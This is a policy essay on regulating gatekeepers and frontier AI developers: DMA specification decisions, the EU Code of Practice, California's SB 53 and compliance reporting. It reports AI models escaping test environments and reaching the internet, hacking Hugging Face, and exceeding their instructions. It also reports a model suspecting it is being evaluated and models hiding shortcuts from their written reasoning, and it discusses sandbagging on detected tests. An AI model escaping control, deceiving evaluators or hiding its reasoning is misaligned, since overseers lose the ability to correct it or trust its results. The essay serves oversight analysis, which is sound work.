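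Certification is the largest change from the draft. Google may limit five of the features to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent third parties will certify them, and each application must receive an answer within four weeks. Google may not add commercial conditions, but it writes the detailed criteria. *Keeping the Gate* points out that these rest on loose requirements, such as that an assistant have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google also approves the outside certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

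Sixteen months earlier, the Commission had told Apple that a gatekeeper may not decide which companies benefit from Article 6(7). An assistant that opens a banking app and presses buttons can do far more damage than a badly made pair of earbuds, so some screening is reasonable. But it is hard to see why Google should control the screening of Gemini's competitors. The line between restricted and open features is also odd. An assistant may need a certificate to change the screen brightness but not to use the live microphone and camera, although the user must consent to both.

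The Commission also loosened the wording. The draft would have required Google to create or open particular APIs, the documented interfaces through which one program calls another. In several places the decision requires only that rivals can do the same things as Google's services. This wording stays useful for longer, because Google must share new functions of the 11 features whenever its own services get them. But compliance is harder to check, because proving equal performance takes experiments on real phones, while testers can check a named API from outside. The decision also requires Google to publish fewer progress reports than the draft did.

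The deadlines also slipped. Most of the draft's deadlines fell on 1 January 2027 (Scott Morton 2026, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*). Under the decision, Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also begin accepting applications. The features must arrive with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let a phone listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

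Scott Morton argued before the decision that this kind of order could keep AI services from tipping to Google as search did. People usually carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone loses users, and a competition case would take a decade. But she was assessing the draft, and she also wrote that a rival assistant would hardly appeal to anyone if it could not act inside other apps. That ability now depends on certification.

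Apple also opposed the draft, although the draft did not apply to iPhones. In its response to the consultation, Apple (2026) warned of accidental recording by voice-activated assistants and of conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. The same article binds Apple, so Apple has an interest in how the Commission applies it to Google.

### Google's search data

Article 6(11) requires Google to share search data with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. The data shows what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked. Search engines use it to learn which pages answer which questions, and Google has far more of it than anyone else.

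Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. To protect privacy, it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. The data was on average four and a half months old, and a full quarterly file could cost €9.9 million. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* (2026), an account of the published reasoning, one company signed up and bought only a small sample.

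The Commission replaced Google's method with one based on the parts of a query. Suppose someone searches for "knee surgeon Leuven waiting list". Google's method drops the query because too few others typed the same phrase. The new method keeps it if more than 50 signed-in users have used each word and the query is not unusually long. If the person adds a rare surname, the new method drops the query. Overall, the new method removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries.

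Next, Google must check that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same language, type of device and region. Danish speakers on tablets in one part of Portugal would probably number fewer than 1,000, so Google would replace the region with the whole country. If the group were still too small, Google would delete the record.

A search query made of common words can still be unique to one person, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out. The Commission therefore requires contracts and audits as well as anonymisation. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data, must not try to identify anyone, and must delete the data after 13 months. An independent auditor must check them before they receive any data and at least once a year afterwards. Google argued that anonymisation must be complete before data leaves its servers,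 and that a contract cannot make up for weak anonymisation. That argument has force because neither Google nor the Commission could easily detect a recipient that secretly broke its contract.

AI chatbots that search the web qualify for Google's search data. The Commission held that the part of a chatbot that finds pages works like any other search engine, although Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants. Chatbot companies may use the data to improve that part but not to train their general models. Google must share data from AI Overviews and the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission left Gemini's data for later talks.

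The Commission tightened the privacy rules considerably after the consultation.

| Subject | Draft, April 2026 | Decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who must share a language, region and device type | 50 | 1,000 |
| Age of the data | Close to real time | At least seven days, in daily batches |
| Exact time of a query, and whether the user typed, spoke or photographed it | Shared | Left out |
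| Linked queries from one person | No maximum | Three |
| Addresses of the pages behind ads | Shared | Left out |
| Length of access | At least five years | Up to five years |
| Who qualifies | Any online search engine | Search engines that also pass tests on sanctions, foreign control, size and data transfers |

To pass the size test, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. This excludes some small newcomers. Google checks applicants and judges whether a foreign state that poses a security risk controls them, a judgement governments normally reserve for themselves.

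Google may charge the cost of sharing plus a limited return, and possibly an extra margin in exceptional cases, such as sales to very large buyers. That removes the old price barrier, but it also means Google earns almost nothing from sharing well and gains from every month of delay. The European Commission's second *Alphabet specification proceedings* page (2026) therefore sets a date for each step. Google had to publish application information by the end of August 2026, template licences and test samples by September, and the finished dataset by November. Prices are due in January 2027, when sharing must start.

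Google challenged both decisions in the General Court at the end of September. It argued that Android is already open to other services and that the search order lacks adequate safeguards, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported. It also asked the court to suspend the search order until judgment, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A suspension would matter more here than in most cases, because nobody can take back data once a rival has learned from it.

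### British requirements and Japanese guidelines

The CMA, the United Kingdom's competition authority, writes conduct requirements for each designated firm rather than specifying a general list of duties. The statute limits the purposes these requirements can serve, and the CMA must consult on a draft and show that each requirement is proportionate. In January 2026, less than four months after designating Google in search, it proposed its first set, covering fair ranking, choice screens, the transfer of people's search data and publishers' control over how Google uses their articles in AI answers. The DMA has no direct equivalent to the publisher requirement, which shows the advantage of writing rules for a particular firm after studying it.

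In February 2026 the CMA took a softer approach to app stores, proposing to accept commitments from Apple and Google on how they review apps, rank them and handle requests for access to phone features. This is quicker than an order, but a company that breaks a commitment has not broken a conduct requirement.

Japan's Fair Trade Commission published guidelines in July 2025, five months before the smartphone act took full effect on 18 December. They explain, with examples, how the authority will interpret each duty. The act allows restrictions on grounds such as cybersecurity, privacy and the protection of young people, and the guidelines describe when a company may rely on them. Apple and Google therefore knew in advance which kinds of security argument could succeed. When the act took effect, Apple began letting iPhone users in Japan open another company's voice assistant with the side button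 and allowing rival app stores that it has authorised. Without a formal proceeding, Japan obtained one of the abilities that the EU ordered for Android, but it left Apple more control over which companies get access.

### What the instructions cost to write

Specification does clarify vague wording, so a company can no longer say that it did not know what the rule required. Article 6(11) is a single paragraph, but the decision applying it is more than 300 pages long and sets out which clicks Google must share and at what price.

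Writing detailed instructions requires people who understand the product as well as the company does. In the search case, the Commission sent Google 32 formal requests for information and hired two outside experts in anonymisation. By its account, they gained effective access to the data they needed only on 8 April 2026, eight days before the draft came out. Google had 10 to 15 engineers testing the same draft and told journalists that they had linked queries to named people in under two hours. The Commission replied that these were hand-picked cases and that the engineers had worked without the safeguards recipients must have. Its own experts found that linking one person's separate searches was usually unreliable, but their report mistakenly gave the success rate for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 as 20%, when it was about 50%.

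Google asked for 90 more days to develop and test a better method. The Commission refused because the law allows no extension beyond six months. A fixed limit helps when a company benefits from delay, but here it also forced officials to decide a difficult privacy question while the testing was still in dispute. They can reopen the decision if new evidence appears, and they must review the measures within two years.

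The consultation brought in both expertise and lobbying. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. Publishing the April draft was still worthwhile, because its threshold of 50 users would have been much weaker than the final 1,000.

The procedure is also slow when measured from the date the duty took effect. Article 6(7) has bound Google since March 2024, but most Android users will not see the results until the summer of 2027. Each new kind of product may need another six months of proceedings and another year of engineering.

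### Where a regulator of AI developers would need the same tool

AI safety laws use terms at least as open to interpretation as "effective interoperability". The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them with methods that reflect the state of the art, which two honest developers could read very differently. Both could truthfully report that they carried out adversarial testing and that their AI agents resisted attempts to hijack them, even if one had its own staff try 100 times and the other paid outside specialists to try 10,000 times with full knowledge of the defences.

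An instruction could specify the attackers' skill and budget, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on, and what result counts as a failure. The amount of computing power matters too, because the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit changes an agent's measured ability. In the search case, for example, the Commission's experts treated the risk as too high if an attacker could probably find a chosen person's searches, identify the author of a random search, or identify many people by fairly simple methods. Google and the Commission still disagreed about the tests, but they could argue over stated criteria.

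Android certification now raises the same question, because someone has to decide when an assistant is adequately protected against attack. Google will write the criteria that its own competitors must meet. A safety authority with technical staff would be better placed to write them, and developers of agents on every platform could use its test.

The six-month procedure would need changes. A developer may replace a model before the decision arrives, so an instruction should also cover the model's successors, much as the Android decision covers new functions of the same feature. Reviews would have to happen more often than every two years. The authority also could not publish every draft, because a malicious reader could learn what to ask from a detailed test for help with biological weapons. It could instead consult rival developers and experts with security clearance. However, rivals have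 less reason to complain about a weak safety test than about a phone feature they cannot access, and they may prefer a weak test for themselves.

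## Safety duties whose content the developer writes

EU legislators wrote the DMA's obligations, and Apple, Meta and Google then disputed what the words meant. The AI laws require a developer to write a safety document on set subjects but let it decide much of the content, including which test results count as dangerous, what it will do when a model produces them, and when to revise the document. A developer therefore has less reason to dispute what a rule means, because it can write one that it already meets.

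### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The testing must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But the article does not specify particular tests or a level of danger at which a provider must hold a model back.

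The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds much of the missing detail. Its chapter on safety and security sets out ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting as independent experts, not as officials.

A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a framework. For each risk, it defines levels of danger, called tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above any the model has reached, and the company must justify why they keep the risk acceptable. The company must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far.

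The company then tests the model and compares the results with its tiers. It must add a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what the model can do and safeguards may fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

The developer explains its decision to release a model in a Model Report to the AI Office. It must state why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable events would undermine that reasoning. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office gets the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office has an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The office also gets the framework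 without redactions.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The safety chapter concerns only a few signatories, since most have no model in the systemic-risk category.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025, Euronews). xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies.

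Companies that don't sign the Code are still bound by Article 55 and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance through other means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the differences, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta, which has not signed, may therefore use different methods but will have to defend them by comparison with the Code.

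Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, even for signatories. A company that departs from its framework has not automatically broken the law, because the binding duty comes from Article 55, but it has lost its easiest way of showing that it complies.

### The state duty to follow a published framework

California goes further than the EU in one respect. Its attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to follow the framework it has published, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute.

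The law is much less demanding about what the document says. It lists ten subjects, among them the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply above them, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly noted that an earlier draft set no particular standards for these plans, and the final text added none. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, finds the same basic combination of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in New York and Illinois.

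Two developers could therefore run the same test on equally capable models and have very different safety duties. One framework might require extra safeguards once a model gives biology graduates materially better results than they get from a search engine, and another only once a model can guide a complete beginner through every step of making and releasing a pathogen. A model that doubled the graduates' success rate but could not guide a beginner through the whole process would trigger safeguards only at the first company. Both frameworks would satisfy SB 53, but a company that signed the EU's Code would have to justify the second threshold to the AI Office and explain its safety margin.

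The developer can also change its framework, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this would let a company raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that had crossed the old threshold, and publish the new framework on 31 March. The company would have to summarise its risk assessments at release, so an attentive reader might notice earlier. The Code instead requires a company to record in a changelog how and why it changed its framework, and to keep it at least at the state of the art.

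| | Digital Markets Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the duty | Legislators | Legislators in outline, independent experts in more detail, the developer for the danger levels | The developer, on ten listed subjects |
| Minimum content | The whole obligation | Four compulsory risks, measurable tiers and a safety margin, for those who sign | A description of the developer's approach |
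| Who can change it | Legislators; the Commission can add detail for one company | The developer, with a changelog | The developer, with published reasons within 30 days |
| What a breach consists of | Conduct that fails the obligation or defeats its aim | Failure to meet Article 55 | Failure to follow the developer's own text |

California lets developers write their own safety frameworks and strictly enforces them, which gives developers a reason to be vague. It is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to "assess cyber risk appropriately". A developer that promises to score every new model in each of four categories breaks its promise if it omits a single score, so it is easier to penalise, even though its framework is more useful to everyone else.

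### The case for letting developers write

Ziosi and colleagues, in their report on California's law, write that rules for fast-moving technology may entrench methods that do not work if they are written too early, but leave people exposed if they are written too late. Their answer is to trust developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, while the government checks what they say. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to gather the knowledge a more detailed law would need.

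The argument from changing methods is strong. If a statute prescribed one test for cyberattack skills, models would soon pass or fail it for reasons that had little to do with those skills, and developers would have to keep running it until legislators changed the law. Under the Code, a company must update its Model Report when better evaluation methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. Samwald and colleagues also want companies to get credit for reaching equal or better safety more efficiently.

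This supports letting developers choose the tests, but gives much weaker support to letting them choose how much danger is acceptable. A developer knows better than any official whether a test brings out a model's abilities, but it has no special insight into how much risk other people should bear, and it earns money by releasing the model. The Commission separated these questions for Google's search data. Google knew its systems best, but the Commission decided how many people must share a language, region and device type before a search record could leave those systems.

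### Companies that judged themselves

The earliest accusation came in 2025, when Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in violation of a safety policy it had published that August. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the discrepancy in the company's own documents. xAI faced no legal consequence under SB 53, which did not apply until the following January.

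The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, requires safeguards to keep models at that level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

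OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks autonomously.

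Apple had also blamed unclear wording when the Commission enforced the DMA's rule on steering, but Apple had not written that rule. OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence itself, could have rewritten it before the release, and explained its meaning only in the report on the model in question. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading is right.

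In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations during the year, and this time the wording at issue was clearer. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet regulators' requirements. It promises to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

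OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

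The accusation looks stronger on loss of control than on manipulation. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and its definition of that risk includes a model that evades its developer's control but doesn't mention manipulation. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers in a report that only the AI Office has seen. Even so, a developer that has promised four ratings should publish them all or explain why any are missing.

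Neither accusation has led to a public ruling. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In August it announced a formal investigation into the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on 29 September it subpoenaed the company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, but it doesn't mention the missing tiers.

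OpenAI meanwhile changed its rules again. In August 2026, when it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite them. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was requiring a safety case (an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough), a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another review before release. These changes seem to tighten the rules, but no authority had to approve them, and a company could loosen its rules the same way.

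That August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. The request could have that effect even if it was sincere.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

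Writing the threshold this way helped, because Anthropic could act without waiting for proof. But five days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were already improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research was probably the main cause and judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If the policy had counted only observed progress, the company could have treated the threshold as unmet by reading the evidence cautiously. No authority could say whether Anthropic should have declared it met in August.

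It is also unclear whether California requires such a threshold. SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to weapons, to serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful supervision, and to a model's escape from control. Faster research is not on that list, although it could lead to those outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues count fully automated AI research among the problems the state has yet to address. The Code does list the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models.

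### When the model recognises the test

Apple's warning screen looked the same to a Commission official as it did to a customer, but a frontier model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. An honest developer can therefore follow its framework exactly and still publish a misleading result.

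In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.2 said it might be in such a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and said that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

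A model that suspects a test may still behave just as it would elsewhere, so the 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 misled anyone. But it does show how little an average may reveal. Suppose a framework allows release if a model breaks a safety rule in fewer than 5% of test runs. The model suspects a test in 96% of runs and then breaks the rule 1% of the time. In the other 4% it breaks the rule half the time:

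0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% = 2.96%

The model passes comfortably. If it rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, it could misbehave there close to 50% of the time. These failure rates are hypothetical, but a framework that limits only the average would not distinguish such a model from a safe one.

A developer can look separately at the runs in which the model suspected nothing. That takes many runs, since only one in 25 would be useful here, and it relies on the model's written reasoning to reveal what it suspected. UK AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

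Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the run by the model's own account would therefore have overstated the improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

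The specification problem also arises between a developer and its model. Google's penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but part of its effect was only to make the model mention them less. Similarly, a legal rule on steering covered Apple's ban but not, at first, the fees that replaced it. A company's lawyers can at least explain how they read a rule, whereas a developer may not know what its model has learned.

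Samwald and colleagues anticipated some of this in the Code, which treats a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk. Its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does badly. Under its quality standard for evaluations, results should be a usable guide to behaviour outside the test, and one suggested way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from the real world. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as parts of the same oversight task. A framework that relies only on audits before release is the most exposed to models recognising tests.

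SB 53 has no comparable provisions. It requires a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but not to report how often the model suspected it was being tested.

### What the DMA's drafters had already worked out

Article 8(1) of the DMA requires the gatekeeper to demonstrate that it complies, and this burden of proof is what AI laws could borrow most easily. The Code already comes close, because a signatory must justify its conclusion that a risk is acceptable. In California, the attorney general must prove that a developer departed from its framework, although the company holds much of the evidence. If the burden had been on the developer in February, OpenAI, which lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, would have had to apply the safeguards until it could show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability. The same rule would suit models that recognise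 when they are being tested. A developer that could not show that its results hold outside the test would have to treat the model as belonging to the next tier up.

A safety duty could go too far if it required proof that a model will never misbehave, since nobody can prove that. Lawmakers would have to require a reasonable showing, for example that the model behaves no worse in runs where it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and accept that some models will be released later.

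A reworded version of the DMA's ban on circumvention, Article 13, would also be useful here. Under SB 53, courts should interpret the statute liberally to serve its purposes, but that helps little when the disputed sentence is in the company's framework. Courts in many countries read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to frameworks. The legislature could also keep any weaker threshold from taking effect until some weeks after publication and from applying to models already in testing. If a developer has several safety documents, as OpenAI does, the law could require it to name the binding one.

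Under these rules, developers would write less, because every unclear sentence would count against them and a short framework full of general phrases is hard to violate. An anti-circumvention clause therefore works only if developers must also include minimum content, such as the Code's measurable tiers for named risks.

Under the DMA, the Commission can set the terms for a single company through specification decisions, but no California agency has an equivalent power. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but neither can tell a developer that its threshold is too high. The EU is better placed because the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works towards a consistent reading of the Code, and the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

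A safety authority would do better to begin with definitions. It could define long-range autonomy, decide which tests count as evidence of it, and specify how a developer must report a suspicion that a model detected it was being tested, while leaving developers free to add better tests. Deciding how much danger is acceptable is harder, and the Commission's experience with Google suggests that an authority needs its own experts and early access to the system before it does so. But leaving that level entirely to developers is also a decision, and under SB 53 it gives the developer with the weakest threshold the fewest duties.

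## Compliance reports, audits and outside witnesses

A gatekeeper or an AI developer can break its rules, whoever wrote them, without anyone outside noticing. Compliance reports are meant to help with this, and gatekeepers have now filed three yearly rounds of them under the DMA.

### What gatekeepers must report

Under Article 11 of the DMA, each gatekeeper sends the Commission a detailed description of how it complies with every obligation, and updates it once a year. The public gets a summary without business secrets.

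Article 15 also requires an independently audited report on profiling, which means using people's data to predict what they will like, buy or click on. The DMA does not require an audit of the yearly compliance report, although that report covers far more.

Article 28 requires a compliance department that is independent of the business side. Its head reports directly to the company's management body, which must approve any decision to remove them. According to the European Commission, compliance officers often act as go-betweens for lawyers and engineers.

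Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, including ones too small for a merger review. They had reported 55 by the end of 2025, and most of that year's deals involved AI companies.

On its own initiative, the Commission added the public workshops where others can question each gatekeeper. In 2025, about 1,800 people registered for six of them.

### What a reader can check

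Microsoft explained in its 2025 report (Windows annex, paragraphs 374 and 375) that people can set the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to open another company's AI service. Anyone with such a keyboard can check this by changing the setting and pressing the key. But they can't find out this way how many people know about the setting, which matters more to companies that make rival assistants.

Amazon said it had reviewed the contracts and policies for its store and advertising service, and had changed or removed terms that might stop businesses or customers from reporting a breach. A seller can check its own contract for such terms, but it can't tell whether Amazon found all of them in everyone else's.

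Even the numbers in a compliance report can mislead. Gatekeepers must not make it needlessly hard to close an account, and they described closing processes with about as many steps as opening one. The European Commission noted that in some cases it was unclear where the closing process began. A company that counts from the page headed "Close your account" might report three steps, while a customer who starts from the home screen might need eight.

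Several respondents to the Commission's consultation called the compliance reports self-serving narratives that nobody had independently verified. People who attended the workshops said gatekeepers gave evasive or incomplete answers, especially about the practical effects of their measures. Some national competition authorities still praised the workshops as an unbureaucratic way to bring the two sides together.

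The European Commission partly agreed, saying in its review that it could tell third parties more about its talks with gatekeepers and the changes that followed. This gap is significant because the Commission relies on those third parties to say whether a change works, and a developer that doesn't know Apple has altered a procedure can't test the new one.

Advertisers have a similar problem. The DMA gives them a right to data for checking what they paid for, but *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) notes that they still struggle to get figures detailed and comparable enough to judge a campaign. Some told the Commission that gatekeepers cite privacy as the reason for withholding detail.

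The audited profiling reports have worked somewhat better. Every gatekeeper filed one, and the Commission used information from Meta's report to prepare its case over the company's combination of personal data. But the reports varied widely in detail, which the EU's privacy regulators said made them hard to compare. An auditor can also confirm that a company profiles people in the way it says without settling whether that profiling is legal.

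In 2023, before the first compliance reports appeared, a group of economists including Amelia Fletcher, Jacques Crémer and Fiona Scott Morton proposed ways to evaluate the DMA. Respondents to the consultation later asked for published performance indicators, independent audits of compliance measures, and compulsory tests with public results. The Commission plans smaller changes, making its template more specific about indicators and trying to improve the public versions of the reports. It sees no need to change the template for acquisitions, probably because it is easy to establish whether a company has agreed to buy another.

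### Who notices a breach

In practice, the Commission learns of most problems from the firms those problems hurt. It says that outside feedback overcomes its lack of information about gatekeepers and is the basis of its enforcement. For example, Foundem could see its traffic collapse, and Epic Games could count the customers who gave up while installing its store.

National courts hear from the same kind of witness. The German email company 1&1 Mail & Media objected that people setting up an Android phone had to use Gmail, and in August 2025 a court in Mainz ordered Alphabet to stop the practice. 1&1 could see the set-up screen on any new Android phone, so it needed no inside information, and it had a clear interest in complaining.

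This reliance also determines where officials look. The European Commission says it gave several obligations less attention because nobody had sent in a substantiated complaint about them. One is the rule that customers must be able to use, inside an app, a subscription they bought elsewhere. The Commission judged compliance with this rule satisfactory, partly because it had heard of no problems. That inference is reasonable when thousands of app developers would notice a breach and lose money from it.

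The inference is weaker for conduct inside a gatekeeper, such as using sellers' private data to compete with them. The Commission needs insiders to report that conduct, and it runs a channel where they can do so anonymously in any official EU language. The channel received 152 submissions between May 2024 and April 2026, or six to seven a month. Several triggered or added to an investigation.

Nobody outside a frontier developer is in 1&1's position. A customer sees a model's answers, but not whether the developer skipped a test, ignored an alarm from its monitoring software or trained a stronger model that never went on sale. Rivals would gain from complaining but can't see these things either. Some customers may prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer requests.

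Watchdogs have caught developers by comparing one published document with another. The Midas Project, for example, noticed that OpenAI's safety reports lacked the risk tiers that OpenAI's framework had promised. If OpenAI had published four tiers and one had been wrong, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare it with. So although a lack of complaints is fairly good evidence that an app store is complying, it is almost no evidence that a frontier developer is.

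### What frontier developers must report

The AI laws rely on four sources of information: documents that developers publish or file, incident reports, audits, and complaints or tips. The frameworks and model reports described in the previous section share the main weakness of the DMA's compliance reports, which is that the company writes them about itself. California also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

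Incident reports are closer to the DMA's acquisition notices, because each one concerns a particular event. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York requires one within 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets the deadline by type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

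The deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so they do nothing to make it look for one. If an AI agent leaves its test environment on 1 March and staff notice on 20 March, the California report is due on 4 April and the New York report on 23 March. If staff never notice, no report is due. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. It links to TechCrunch stories about OpenAI agents that had reached the open internet without the company's knowledge.

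California's definition is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first. This definition leaves out many near misses, and reports of those are the most useful for preventing accidents. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymized yearly summary from January 2027.

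Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which the DMA does not require for its main compliance reports. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditor checks. An audit that only confirms that a developer followed a vaguely worded framework will be easy to pass.

The EU has the widest range of complaint tools. The scientific panel can send alerts to the AI Office, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to it about the model's provider. These companies resemble the app developers in the DMA's system, and they will probably be useful on matters they can see, such as missing documentation. They won't see a developer's internal tests. The AI Office has had a whistleblower channel for those since November 2025, and EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026.

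### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have started to fill the gap themselves by letting in outside evaluators. The non-profit METR has the longest record. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The pilot showed that four competitors would accept the same examiner at once, though for a limited time and on agreed terms.

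In September 2026, after a series of incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. He compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks.

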